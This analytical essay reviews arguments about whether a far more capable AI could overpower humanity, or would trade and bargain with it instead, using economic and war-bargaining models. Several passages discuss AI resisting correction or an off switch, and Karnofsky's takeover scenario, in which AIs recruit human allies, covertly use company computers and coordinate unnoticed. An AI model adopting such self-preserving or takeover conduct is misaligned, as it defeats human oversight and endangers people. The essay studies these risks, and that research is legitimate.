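The conquistadors also had several failures, although Kokotajlo says they did not have many. Maya warriors drove off Francisco Hernández de Córdoba's expedition in 1517, two years before Cortés landed, and only four of the roughly 300 men whom Pánfilo de Narváez led into Florida in 1528 survived. The conquests show that a small force can sometimes exploit a divided society, but they are poor evidence about intelligence in particular, because nobody has shown that the Spaniards were more intelligent than the people they defeated.

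### Rulers who need no followers

Even the conquistadors ruled through local nobles, soldiers and workers. In *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), the philosopher David Hume wrote that "Force is always on the side of the governed", who far outnumber their rulers. A tyrant who frightens the population with an army must still persuade the army to obey. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can ignore orders and taxpayers can stop paying.

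*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a dictator whose AI systems obeyed him and ran the main functions of the state would no longer depend on human cooperation. Coups would also become easier. In the past they required many conspirators, any of whom might reveal the plot, but *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) suggests that a small group with advanced AI could carry one out. An AI that ruled for itself would not need even a small group of people, provided that machines could also run the power stations, mines and factories it depended on.

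Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could lose power without a coup or any plan to seize control. They observe that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they need human work. Wages make up about 60 percent of American national income, and consumer spending about 70 percent. If machines did the work more cheaply, wages would shrink and so would people's influence as customers. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to do what its citizens wanted.

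In the milder scenario, people remain comfortable but lose their influence over the economy's direction. In the more severe one, machines outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford necessities. Both scenarios require only that machines be better value for money than the people they replace, even if no machine is smarter than a human genius.

Oil states partly show what happens when a government doesn't need its citizens' taxes. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, says that Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman neglect their citizens for this reason, and that most of their people live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend heavily on their citizens while giving them little say in politics. Their example suggests that people lose political influence before they lose their income. But oil states still have a reason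 to keep people content, because they employ human soldiers and fear revolts, and a state with robot soldiers might not have that reason.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that people would resist a gradual loss of power. He says that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as protests, political movements and open conflict. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise argues that concentrated power isn't enough to show that a catastrophe would follow, and that anyone predicting one must explain why attempts to correct the problem would fail.

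Kulveit and colleagues' explanation is that companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more workers. This is plausible but doesn't settle who would win. Strikes and tax revolts work best while the economy still needs people, so much depends on whether people notice the danger before the economy stops needing them. Jedlička's objection is strong against a prediction of steady decline, but weaker against the claim that people would be in a bad position if they resisted too late.

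Replacing officials with AI may be harder than replacing soldiers. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), by the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi, treats AI as a way of processing information about society, comparable to markets and bureaucracies, all of which lose information by simplifying. In Maoist China, provincial officials exaggerated their harvests, the central government took grain based on the inflated figures, and over 30 million people starved. If the leadership used AI to read its officials' reports, the officials would write them to impress the AI. Repression adds to the problem, because people who are afraid to protest leave little data for training AI to predict unrest.

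Farrell and Shalizi also argue that no machine can find the best answer when goals conflict and nobody agrees on how to weigh them. During the Second World War, for example, American officials had to divide production between the army and civilians. An AI can choose a division, but it can't work out which one is right by optimising.

That second argument shows why government by AI might be unjust or unpopular, but not why it would be weak, since a ruler who cares only about its own goals doesn't have to weigh everyone else's. The argument about information applies to any ruler, but a superintelligence with its own sensors and robots would depend less on what officials chose to report. Farrell and Shalizi are mainly discussing today's language models and their likely descendants. A badly informed government can also stay in power for a long time, as Mao's did despite the famine.

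### Hundreds of millions of ordinary minds

Karnofsky believes that AI could defeat humanity even if no machine were much smarter than a person. He assumes that the first AI able to do whatever a person can do from a computer will arrive around 2036. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. Using estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he concludes that the computers that trained it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

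That is over 100 times the personnel of the American armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one, so he expects their number could reach billions. Many might have the skills of highly paid engineers or scientists.

The starting number of copies depends on how much computing power it takes to train the model compared with running a copy. If running one took ten times as much computing power as Karnofsky assumes, there would be tens of millions of copies instead of hundreds of millions, which is still more skilled workers than any company or army employs.

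Karnofsky sets aside the question of why AIs would attack people and asks only whether they would win if they did. He doubts that people could simply unplug the machines, because the AIs could recruit human allies to rent servers for them, or pretend to be working for a company while using its computers for themselves. They could then develop weapons or take over robots and drones that people had already connected to AIs. He compares the AIs to a huge population of skilled humans on another planet who attack us over the internet, and thinks we would be right to worry about those people even though they had no bodies here.

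Large numbers don't guarantee power, however. Around 1900, about a thousand senior British officials governed some 300 million Indians, with Indian soldiers and clerks doing most of the work. The Indians could have made British rule impossible by refusing to cooperate, but organising so many people to refuse was extremely difficult. Karnofsky's argument likewise depends on the AIs acting together. He recognises this when discussing the hope that AIs belonging to different companies and governments would keep one another in check. He answers that if the AIs coordinate against people, what matters is their total strength compared with that of humans.

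Karnofsky makes a good case that AIs working together could win, but he doesn't show that they would cooperate. Copies of one system might cooperate more easily than strangers do, because they would share the same skills and perhaps the same goals. But identical copies given different tasks by different owners could still have opposing aims, and to work together they would need to communicate without anyone noticing. If many AIs stayed loyal to people, humanity would have a large and skilled workforce on its side.

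His argument doesn't need the mind step, because numbers and speed alone could make machines impossible to resist. So even someone who thinks no mind could be much smarter than Einstein has a reason to worry about AI. But people would also have less reason to discard what they know about politics, because such machines would face familiar problems, such as finding allies, keeping secrets and deciding whether a fight was worth the risk.

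## Would a far stronger AI still gain from trading with humans?

Even an AI that could win a fight against humanity might get more of what it wants by trading. People who doubt this often say, "We don't trade with ants," meaning that humans are so much stronger and cleverer than ants that we never need to bargain with them. Ants have almost nothing we want, and we could take anything we did want.

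### What ants could earn

Grace (2023) thinks this explanation is wrong, because ants could do many jobs that people would pay for. They could clean the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, dig small tunnels, drive pests off crops or stay out of our kitchens. We can kill ants and take their food, but we can get almost none of these services by force.

An ant eats about 2 milligrams of food a day, so a colony of a million needs 2 kilograms, which costs about $3 if the ants will eat sugar. Grace adds something to tempt them away from foraging and guesses that the colony would work for $5 a day. To estimate what that would buy, she uses meat ants, which take perhaps three weeks to strip a 1.5-kilogram carcass, or about 70 grams a day. She guesses that a small cafeteria produces less than 50 grams of crumbs a day, so the colony could keep the cafeteria floor clean for $5 a day,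 while a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour.

These are rough guesses that leave out hygiene and supervision. But the margin is wide, and people have fewer disadvantages when sweeping a floor than when working inside a pipe. Grace thinks we don't hire ants because we can't tell them what we want or that we would pay for it. Ants may also lack the concepts to understand an offer and the memory to keep a promise for five minutes. An AI could talk to us, so it would not face this communication obstacle. We also wouldn't need to understand all its ideas, since even being able to tell an ant "go over there and we won't kill you" would be useful.

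People profit from honeybees without talking to them. Beekeepers house bees, feed them syrup, drive them to orchards that need pollinating and take their honey. The bees get food and shelter, but the keeper sets all the terms. An AI that found people useful could bargain with them, or it could manage them the way beekeepers manage bees.

Grace concedes that ants can do things people can't, whereas AI systems will probably one day do everything people do. We would then be less useful to AI than ants that could communicate would be to us. She replies that this need not happen as soon as AI becomes very powerful, so people may keep some niche uses for a while. Even a creature without skills can offer to move out of the way, but the value of that offer depends on how easily the creature could be removed. A homeowner who would otherwise pay an exterminator $200 might give ants a good deal of honey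 to leave, but one with free, instant poison would give them nothing.

### Comparative advantage

A trading partner that is worse at everything can still be useful. Economists explain this with the law of comparative advantage, usually credited to David Ricardo. Yudkowsky (2024) illustrates it in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns.

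| Hours of work needed | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| To make 10 hotdogs | 6 | 10 |
| To make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| To get 30 of each without trade | 26 | 50 |
| To get 30 of each with trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia is faster than Sylvania at making both buns and hotdogs. With trade, it makes 60 buns and 15 hotdogs, and swaps 30 of the buns for 15 of Sylvania's 45 hotdogs. Both countries save time because Freedonia has to give up 2.25 buns to make one more hotdog, while Sylvania gives up only 1.5. Any exchange rate between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hotdog benefits both of them.

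In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2024) applies the same reasoning to wages. He accepts that AI may become better than people at every task, but argues that most people could still have well-paid jobs. In his example, a certain amount of computing power can create $1,000 of value by running an AI doctor for an hour, or $2,000 by running an AI electrical engineer. A human doctor creates $200 in the same hour. If the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, together they create $2,200. If the AI sees the patient, they create $1,000 plus less than $200 from the human's second-best job. So the human should see the patient, even though the AI is five times as good at it.

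The example works because computing power is scarce, so using it for one task means not using it for another. Readers objected that computing keeps getting cheaper. Smith answered that cheaper AI makes society richer, and that a richer society will spend more on AI's best uses, so there will always be a better use for AI than the work left to people.

He is right that an AI's time never becomes free. But companies will keep building computers as long as another one earns more than it costs. Suppose they can add enough computing for an hour of AI doctoring for $150. Nobody then has to take an AI away from engineering to treat the patient. If five hours with the human doctor are worth one hour with the AI, she can charge at most $30 an hour. Her comparative advantage is still in medicine, but it no longer gives her a good income.

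According to *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage*, the principle of comparative advantage implies that some human labour will keep some value, but it doesn't settle how many jobs there will be, what they will pay or who will get the gains. *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that people still keep horses for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car.

Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* argues that computing will stay scarce compared with human labour. It puts the gates on today's chips about 48 nanometres apart and the smallest possible gate at 0.34 nanometres, the width of a carbon atom, and concludes that engineers can improve density only about 140-fold. But 140 is a ratio of lengths, and shrinking a chip's parts that much in both directions would fit nearly 20,000 times as many in the same area. Manufacturers can also make more chips even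 if they can't make the parts smaller. The article's arguments about other constraints, such as land, capital and electricity, are more persuasive.

Smith recognises that electricity is also a problem for his argument, because people need energy to live, unlike computer chips. If more energy were enough to make more AI, AI owners might bid up the price of energy until many people could not afford food or fuel. Similarly, farming for export is thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions of people in India in the late nineteenth century, because local resources were sold to richer buyers far away.

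Smith doubts it would go that far with AI. Chip factories become more expensive every few years but energy does not, which suggests that something other than energy limits the supply of computing. He also expects governments to step in before people starve. When he republished the essay in 2026, he described it as partly an argument for laws that stop data centres from taking too much of the land and energy that people need.

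All of this assumes that people own the AI and can tax or regulate it. Smith lists the possibility that AI will come to own itself as a separate worry. His argument is much weaker in that case, because a government can't easily ration the energy of a machine stronger than the government.

### Taking instead of trading

Ricardo's law compares trading with leaving each other alone. Yudkowsky's objection is that the stronger side may have a third option, which is to take the weaker side's resources. In the hotdog example, trade saves Freedonia one hour of work in 26. If Sylvania's land would save it five hours, Freedonia would do better to seize the land, unless the conquest cost it more than four. In general, a selfish party that is strong enough will take rather than trade when

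value of the resources − cost of taking them > gain from trade.

Yudkowsky writes that the usual arithmetic of comparative advantage assumes everyone's labour continues to exist. Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things after cars arrived, but their work was not always worth the hay they needed to live. Similarly, Europeans in the Americas could often gain more from the land than from the work of the people living on it. They traded when they wanted something only those people could supply. For two centuries, fur traders in North America relied on native hunters for pelts, while settlers who wanted farmland mostly wanted the inhabitants gone.

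Yudkowsky disputes some people's hope that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the solar system contains so much else. Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, so a superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose only that fraction of its energy by leaving a gap for us. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's wealth, when he had about $170 billion, was $77. He could easily afford to send a stranger $77, but that doesn't give him a reason to. People could try to offer the superintelligence something worth as much to it as the sunlight, but it would trade only if it couldn't get the same thing with fewer resources some other way, including by using our sunlight to make it.

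The comparison is fair about motives, but it ignores what the machine could lose by taking the sunlight. If people could do the equivalent of $100 in damage, the machine would lose less by leaving the gap. Yudkowsky also has to assume that some superintelligence will want all the sunlight it can get. His main reason is that AI companies profit from systems that pursue hard problems relentlessly, so a company that accidentally built an easygoing system would then build a more relentless one. That makes ambitious systems likely, though a machine can work tirelessly on a problem without wanting unlimited resources for itself.

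Yudkowsky accepts that a superintelligence would need few resources to look after us if it wanted to. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, a tiny part of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

### Thompson's four cases

The economist Henry Thompson is more hopeful about machines that don't care about us at all. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), he imagines a machine that wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which humans own. It can buy the zinc or steal it. He works through four situations, weakening the humans' position each time.

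A government can punish theft. The AI gains most by stealing without being punished, less by trading honestly, and least by stealing and being punished, so it trades if it expects punishment. It will expect punishment only if people would be better off punishing the theft than tolerating it, because otherwise they would back down after the theft.

*Rival machines.* The machine is too strong to punish, but others equally strong operate nearby, and people can move some of their zinc production to a rival that steals less. The machine may then prefer to *skim*, taking little enough that people stay. Call its gain from taking everything *S*, its gain in each period from skimming *T*, and its gain in each later period once people have fled *s*. Its patience is δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a gain in the next period is worth compared with the same gain now. Skimming for ever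 is worth *T*/(1 − δ), and stealing is worth *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ), so the machine skims if

δ ≥ (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*).

If *S* = 10, *T* = 6 and *s* = 2, the AI skims when δ is at least 0.5. At δ = 0.9, skimming is worth 60 and stealing is worth 28.

*A patient monopolist.* If one machine dominates or all of them collude, people have nowhere to flee. Thompson borrows the economist Mancur Olson's idea that a secure ruler has an "encompassing interest" in what his subjects produce. People who lose everything stop producing more than they must, so a patient machine taxes them instead of taking everything. The condition is the same as before, except that *s* is now low because people have given up rather than left. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient, since it can make backups and has no natural lifespan. He warns that making AI systems short-sighted in the hope of making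 them safer could instead produce machines that plunder.

Trade on credit can work even when the machine has only one opportunity to take anything and so has no future income to protect. People can still defend themselves by producing only enough to live on, which leaves nothing worth stealing. The machine can then ignore them or pay in advance for zinc they have yet to make. If trade is worth 8 to it and ignoring people is worth 6, it pays in advance when it values later delivery at 75 percent (6/8) or more of immediate delivery. If it is less patient, it ignores people and they stay poor. Thompson adapts this case from a study of bandits and the people they robbed in precolonial west central Africa.

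He concludes that the machine will take everything, the worst outcome, only if three conditions hold at once: people can't impose credible sanctions, they have no exit, and the machine is short-sighted.

Avoiding complete predation is a low standard for success. Thompson says his argument about the monopolist also covers slavery, because a patient owner would give slaves food, healthcare and education to the extent that this raised their output. In that case, people would avoid complete predation but still lose their freedom and most of what they produced.

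### If human work loses its value

The sanctions case doesn't require human work to be worth anything, since a fine or a power cut hurts the machine either way. The other three cases do, because a machine that skims, taxes or pays in advance wants what people will produce later. Thompson defends this assumption in a footnote by appealing to comparative advantage. The machine could make zinc better than we can, but its processing power might be more valuable in interstellar engineering.

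The assumption supports much of his conclusion. If human output becomes worthless to the machine, *T* and *s* both fall to zero, and the condition for taxing people becomes δ ≥ 1. No machine is that patient, so any machine would take whatever people already have. Moving to a rival wouldn't help people if the rivals had no use for workers either.

Patience can even make things worse. Suppose that, in the example above, the machine could make a single payment of 20 for robots that produce 9 in every period from the same mines, starting immediately. With δ = 0.5, the robots are worth 18 − 20 = −2, while taxing people is worth 12, so the machine keeps the people. With δ = 0.9, the robots are worth 90 − 20 = 70 and taxing people only 60, so it replaces them. Even a patient machine can therefore choose the worst outcome if it finds a better use for the mines. The defence in the fourth case has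 a similar weakness, because people can refuse to produce zinc but can't withhold the ore if the machine is able to mine it without them.

Thompson briefly discusses a self-sufficient AI at the end. He thinks it would have little reason to steal, though it might harm people as a side effect, as a factory does when it pollutes a river. People could then pay it to stop. But he describes this AI as indifferent to everything they own, so it is hard to see what they would pay with. A self-sufficient AI might also not be indifferent, since it could have no use for human workers and still want the land they live on.

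Thompson's model remains useful for the period when machines are too strong to punish but still need people, and that period could be long. The model is much weaker evidence about what happens once they no longer need people.

### How much independence leaves room for a deal

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, treats the machine's need for people as a variable. He also sets a higher standard than Thompson, asking when people would be better off than they were before advanced AI existed. In his model, humans and an AI divide one unit of resources, and humans get a share *x*. The other quantities are:

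- κ, the AI's capability, which is how much of its goal it achieves with each unit of resources
- θ, its independence, which is the fraction of its productivity that it would keep without human support, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it
- *x̄*, the share that sustains human labour, institutions and infrastructure
- *x*ₕ, the share that makes humans as well off as they were before AI

*x*ₕ is less than 1 because AI lets people do more with each unit of resources. If they can do ten times as much, they need only a tenth of the resources to be as well off as before.

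Suppose the AI gives no weight to human welfare. If it leaves people a share *x* and gets their help, it achieves κ(1 − *x*). If it keeps everything and does without them, it achieves κθ. It gains from the deal only if 1 − *x* is greater than θ, so the most it will offer is 1 − θ. People need more than *x*ₕ to gain, and at least *x̄* to be able to help. Both sides can therefore beat their baselines only if

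θ < 1 − max(*x̄*, *x*ₕ).

With *x̄* = 0.05 and *x*ₕ = 0.1, the limit is 0.9. An AI that is 60 percent independent gains from any deal that leaves people between 5 and 40 percent of the resources, and people gain from any deal that leaves them more than 10 percent. An AI that is 95 percent independent will offer less than 5 percent, which is less than half of the 10 percent people need.

Capability appears on both sides of the comparison, so it cancels out. An AI that is half independent loses half its output without people, even if it is a thousand times as capable as another. So in this model, trade ends when the AI no longer needs people, however capable it is. This agrees with Grace's point that usefulness and power need not change together.

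Mohseni assumes that AI will become more independent of humans as it becomes more capable, because it will learn to do all human work and robots will take over chip production. He acknowledges that new tasks for people might keep appearing, in which case AI's independence would not increase with its capability.

The formula also shows how far comparative advantage helps. If people have something useful to add, θ is below 1, but the AI gains from trading with them only if what they add is worth more than the share of resources they need. When tractors arrived, horses' work was no longer worth the resources they needed, and most horses and mules in the United States disappeared. Mohseni gives another example, from biology. Nearly all complex cells depend on mitochondria, which supply energy and do other essential work, but the single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria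 after it acquired another way of doing that work.

Even when a good deal is possible, people may not get it. If the AI has nearly all the bargaining power, it will give people only the minimum that keeps them working or what they would get without a deal, whichever is more. In the example, people who receive *x̄* = 0.05 have about 62 percent of their earlier welfare, and this can happen even when the AI depends on them completely. Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of its parameters. A deal that benefited both sides was possible in 62.3 percent of them, but without alignment the two sides reached one in only 36.8 percent. These figures depend on the parameter ranges he chose and are not probabilities.

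Competition also affects how much people gain. Mohseni finds, in agreement with Thompson's second case, that rival AIs bid up the human share, though never above 1 − θ. Competition among people lowers it. If an AI can buy what it needs from several identical groups, they undercut one another until each gets no more than it would have without a deal. People therefore have more leverage if a single coalition controls something the AI can't get elsewhere, such as the supply of chips. That leverage belongs to the coalition's members, and Mohseni notes that everyone else would depend on how those members treated them.

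People have leverage over an independent AI only if they can reduce what it achieves. Mohseni measures this loss as a fraction γ of what the AI could achieve with all the resources, and shows that an uncaring, fully independent AI will leave people the share they need only if γ is greater than *x*ₕ. Suppose people could destroy 200 units of the AI's output. If it could produce 1,000, γ is 0.2, which is enough in the example. If it could produce 10,000, γ is 0.02, and the same damage no longer protects them. Even when this leverage works, the arrangement isn't mutually beneficial, because the AI would be better off if people didn't exist.

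### How much a machine would have to care

If people can neither help an AI nor hurt it, they will be better off than before only if it cares about them. Mohseni measures alignment as a weight α, from 0 to 1, that the AI puts on human welfare. It puts the remaining weight, 1 − α, on its own goal. Leaving people the share *x*ₕ costs the AI κ*x*ₕ of its own output and gives people their earlier level of welfare, which he calls *b*ₕ. The AI gains from doing so only if α*b*ₕ is greater than (1 − α)κ*x*ₕ. Rearranged, the required alignment is at least

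κ*x*ₕ/(κ*x*ₕ + *b*ₕ).

The table uses *b*ₕ = 0.632, the value in Mohseni's calculations, and *x*ₕ = 0.1. The last column gives the exact requirement when the AI has all the bargaining power.

| Capability κ | Required alignment, at least | With all the bargaining power on the AI's side |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.996 |

The more an AI can do with a unit of resources, the more it gives up by leaving that unit to people, and the more it has to care about them to do so.

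These numbers depend on the units used to measure human welfare and the AI's output. Counting paperclips in boxes of ten instead of singly would reduce κ from 100 to 10 and the lower bound from 0.94 to 0.61, without changing the AI's behavior. A value of 0.94 therefore doesn't mean that the AI must be 94 percent good. For any fixed choice of units, however, the lower bound approaches 1 as κ*x*ₕ grows without limit.

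The most doubtful part of the argument is the claim that κ*x*ₕ grows without limit. If human needs shrink as fast as capability grows, this product stays the same. For example, if κ rises from 10 to 1,000 while *x*ₕ falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the product stays at 1 and the bound stays at 0.61. Mohseni accepts this but thinks technology can reduce people's need for land, food and energy only up to a point, while an AI with an open-ended goal can use whatever resources it gets.

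Many goals are not open-ended; a machine that wants to run one factory well gains little from a second planet. When Mohseni repeated his calculations for an AI whose goal didn't become more valuable as its capability grew, no combination of parameters required alignment of 0.9 or more. In combinations where the AI was very independent, had strong bargaining power and could do people serious harm in a conflict, the median requirement was 0.51, compared with 0.98 when the goal did become more valuable with capability. So the model supports the claim that some care is necessary much better than the claim that it must be nearly perfect.

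One AI that cares about people might not be enough if there are many AIs. An AI that leaves resources to people has less to grow with than one that keeps everything. Mohseni calculates that if each AI grows in proportion to what it keeps, selfish ones spread unless the expected penalty for selfishness is at least as large as the share that caring ones give away. For example, caring AIs might leave people 10 percent of their resources, while inspectors confiscate half the resources of each selfish AI they catch. If the inspectors catch 30 percent of selfish AIs, the expected penalty is 15 percent, which is enough. If they catch only 10 percent, the penalty is 5 percent, and selfish AIs take over. Growth rates matter less if AI developers decide which systems people use.

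### An AI that has no need of us

An AI that no longer needs people may also have less reason to harm them, an objection Mohseni attributes to Matthew Barnett. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) argues that the vast majority of unaligned AIs would have no compelling reason to harm humans if the law allowed AIs to own property and trade. For example, a paperclip maximiser with roughly human abilities would do better to earn money and buy paperclips than to steal them, because stealing would risk imprisonment or deactivation, and it could make no paperclips during that time.

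Like Thompson's case of sanctions, that example depends on the machine being weak enough to punish. A commenter under Barnett's post objects that an AI which doesn't care about people might gain from secretly releasing a pandemic. People could pay it not to, but that would be extortion, and it could return with a higher demand. The commenter argues that the terms would get worse as people became less able to resist, until the AI offered them only a painless death in return for not resisting. Even that would be better for both sides than a fight, so we learn very little about how good a deal is from knowing that both sides prefer it to fighting.

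Mohseni's broader version of the objection doesn't depend on punishment, and he accepts part of it. If an AI can get everything it wants without touching anything people have, failed bargaining ends trade but leaves people no worse off than before. They become worse off only if the AI wants the same resources they do. It could get those without attacking anyone, by outbidding people for land, energy and materials, as in Smith's exception.

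People need nothing from most ants and leave most of them alone, and ants still live in enormous numbers on every continent except Antarctica. But a builder who wants the ground under a nest will dig it up without considering a trade. Similarly, how people fared alongside an independent AI would depend on how much of the Earth it wanted and whether anyone could still enforce people's property rights.

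Mohseni adds that people may want more than goods. Barnett's objection holds for people who care only about what they consume, since a machine with limited goals could satisfy them while giving up little. But many people would also want to be able to correct the machine, which it has a reason to resist because a correction could stop it from achieving its goal. Suppose people put a weight *c* on this control, and full control would let them correct the machine with probability ρ. If the machine could otherwise achieve its goal completely and has all the bargaining power, it accepts correction only if its alignment is at least ρ/(ρ + *c*). With *c* = 0.2, the requirement is 0.33 when people would correct it 10 percent of the time and 0.71 when they would correct it 50 percent of the time. The requirement doesn't rise with the machine's capability, but it applies even to a machine with modest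 goals.

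## Could humans and a far stronger AI make promises and threats that hold?

A deal that would benefit both humans and an AI is no use if either side expects the other to break it. Political scientists have studied the same problem between governments, which have no higher court that can enforce their agreements.

### Why enemies usually gain by settling

War destroys lives and property, so two governments that knew how a war would end could both gain by agreeing to that result without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why they sometimes fight anyway. In his model, sides A and B dispute a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability *p*, and the war costs the two sides c_A and c_B. On average, fighting gives A *p* − c_A and gives B 1 − *p* − c_B. Both sides therefore prefer peace if A's share is anywhere between

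*p* − c_A and *p* + c_B.

The width of this range is c_A + c_B, so an acceptable split exists whenever fighting costs anything. For example, suppose two people can either divide $100 peacefully or pay $20 each to fight for all of it with even odds. Fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

Fearon assumes that the sides can divide the prize. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, replies that a deal is possible even if they can't. They could draw lots, with the same odds of winning as in a war, and avoid the losses from fighting. But this works only if the loser accepts the result, and the loser might prefer to fight.

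That leaves two main explanations of why rational enemies go to war. They may disagree about who would win, because each side has secrets and a reason to exaggerate its strength. Or they may face a commitment problem, where one side would later break a deal that suits both. In *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), the political scientist Erik Gartzke argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so chance partly determines which disputes end in war.

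The model also applies to unequal sides, but the possible deals are worse for the weaker one. Suppose an AI would win a war against humans with probability 0.95, and fighting would do each side damage worth 0.2 of the prize. The AI can expect 0.95 − 0.2 = 0.75 from a war, so it will leave humans at most 0.25. Humans can expect 0.05 − 0.2 = −0.15, so they would rather give up the whole prize than fight.

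### When one side is getting stronger

A promise is especially hard to trust when the side making it will soon be much stronger. Suppose humans and an AI divide a prize of 1 in each of two periods. They can fight in either period. If they do, each side loses 0.2 and the winner keeps the prize from then on. Humans would win with probability 0.8 in the first period but only 0.05 in the second.

If humans fight immediately, they can expect 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.4. If they wait, the AI can let them have the whole first prize but will leave them at most 0.25 of the second. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.25, so humans do better by attacking.

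| | Humans expect | The AI expects |
|---|---|---|
| War in the first period | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Peace, with the most the AI would later leave humans | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Peace, if the AI promises humans 0.5 in the second period and keeps its word | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The promise in the last row would make both sides better off than war. But in the second period the AI could get 0.75 by fighting and only 0.5 by keeping its word. Humans can foresee this, so they attack even though both sides know of a better outcome.

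Under Powell's general test, war follows if the rising side's payoff from fighting grows from one period to the next by more than the two sides would save by keeping the peace. Here the AI's payoff rises by 0.55, from 0.2 to 0.75, while peace saves only 0.4. The example treats the losses from war as a fixed amount, as Fearon does, whereas Powell assumes that war destroys a fraction of the prize. If war destroyed a fifth of the prize, fighting now would be worth 1.28 to humans and waiting at most 1.24, so they would still attack.

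With other numbers, humans would keep the peace. If they still had a 30 percent chance of winning in the second period, waiting would be worth up to 1.5. Or if their chance in the first period had already fallen to 60 percent, fighting would be worth only 1.0. So humans have a reason to attack only while they are strong and expect to become weak quickly.

Fearon points out that the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect an attack. In 1914, German leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power. A Russian promise to show restraint in the Balkans would have been worthless, because Austria would have had to put up with a more aggressive Russian policy once Russia was stronger.

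With AI, humans might be able to act early without a war. Mohseni considers a case in which humans can halt the transition to a more capable, independent AI and keep the terms they already have. They will halt it if they expect worse terms later, even when some later division would benefit both sides. If the AI could commit in advance to such a division, humans would never halt a transition that could benefit both sides.

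Enough alignment would also solve the problem, but a moderate amount can make it worse. In one of Mohseni's examples, humans wastefully halt a moderately aligned AI in more situations than one that doesn't care about them. The moderately aligned AI gives them better terms at the start, so they have more to lose if they don't halt it. The wasteful halting ends only when alignment is nearly perfect.

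### Why war with AI may be especially likely

The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) that information failures and commitment problems are both especially likely between humans and AI. He is writing about AIs that have broadly human abilities, have goals that conflict with ours, and can reason about what an opponent will do.

Governments can judge each other's strength from past wars and military spending, but nobody has fought an AI or knows how to estimate its chance of victory from test scores. Such a war might also be fought over control of computers rather than territory, with weapons nobody has used before. Even with the same evidence, humans and AIs might reach different conclusions because they reason differently. Goldstein adds that people who assume AI will always be docile may put their own chance of winning at 100 percent and see no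 reason to bargain.

Uncertainty about an AI's strength can lead to war even if humans reason perfectly. Suppose they think an AI is equally likely to be strong, with a 95 percent chance of winning, or weak, with a 50 percent chance. If war does each side damage worth 0.2 of the prize, a strong AI will fight unless it gets at least 0.75 of the prize, and a weak one will fight unless it gets at least 0.3. Offering 0.75 guarantees peace and leaves humans 0.25. Offering 0.3 leaves them 0.7 if the AI is weak, but leads to war if it is strong, which is worth 0.05 − 0.2 = −0.15 to them. The smaller offer is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.275 on average. That is more than 0.25, so humans should make the smaller offer even though it carries a 50 percent chance of war.

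A strong AI can't prevent this war by announcing its strength, because a weak one would make the same announcement. It could prove its strength by breaking into a power grid, for example, but people would then repair the flaw it used.

Goldstein also expects large shifts in power. AI improves predictably with more data and computing power, so companies have a reason to keep investing in both. AI systems may increasingly improve other AI systems, and some abilities have appeared suddenly as models grew. He considers sudden jumps particularly dangerous because they leave little time to adjust a deal.

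The evidence for sudden jumps in ability is disputed. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many apparent jumps come from tests that give no credit for nearly correct answers. But power can change sharply even when ability rises smoothly, as chess programs' odds of winning did while their ratings climbed steadily.

Some compromises would shift power between humans and an AI. An AI that accepted an off switch would be weaker in every later dispute, because people could threaten to use it. Humans would likewise be weaker after letting an AI improve itself a little. Each side therefore has a reason to refuse even a small concession, unless it can trust the other not to exploit the advantage.

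Goldstein's third concern is that a war with AI would be hard to limit. Enemies sometimes limit a war without a formal agreement by respecting obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the line between ordinary weapons and poison gas. The economist Thomas Schelling called these *focal points*. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and its opponent gets 0.3. Holding back is worthwhile only if the other side is more than 50 percent likely to do the same.

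Focal points work best when both sides have similar things to lose. An AI may have no cities or civilians, so people could not offer to spare its civilians in exchange for the AI sparing theirs. Its computers may also be in human cities, where attacking them would kill people.

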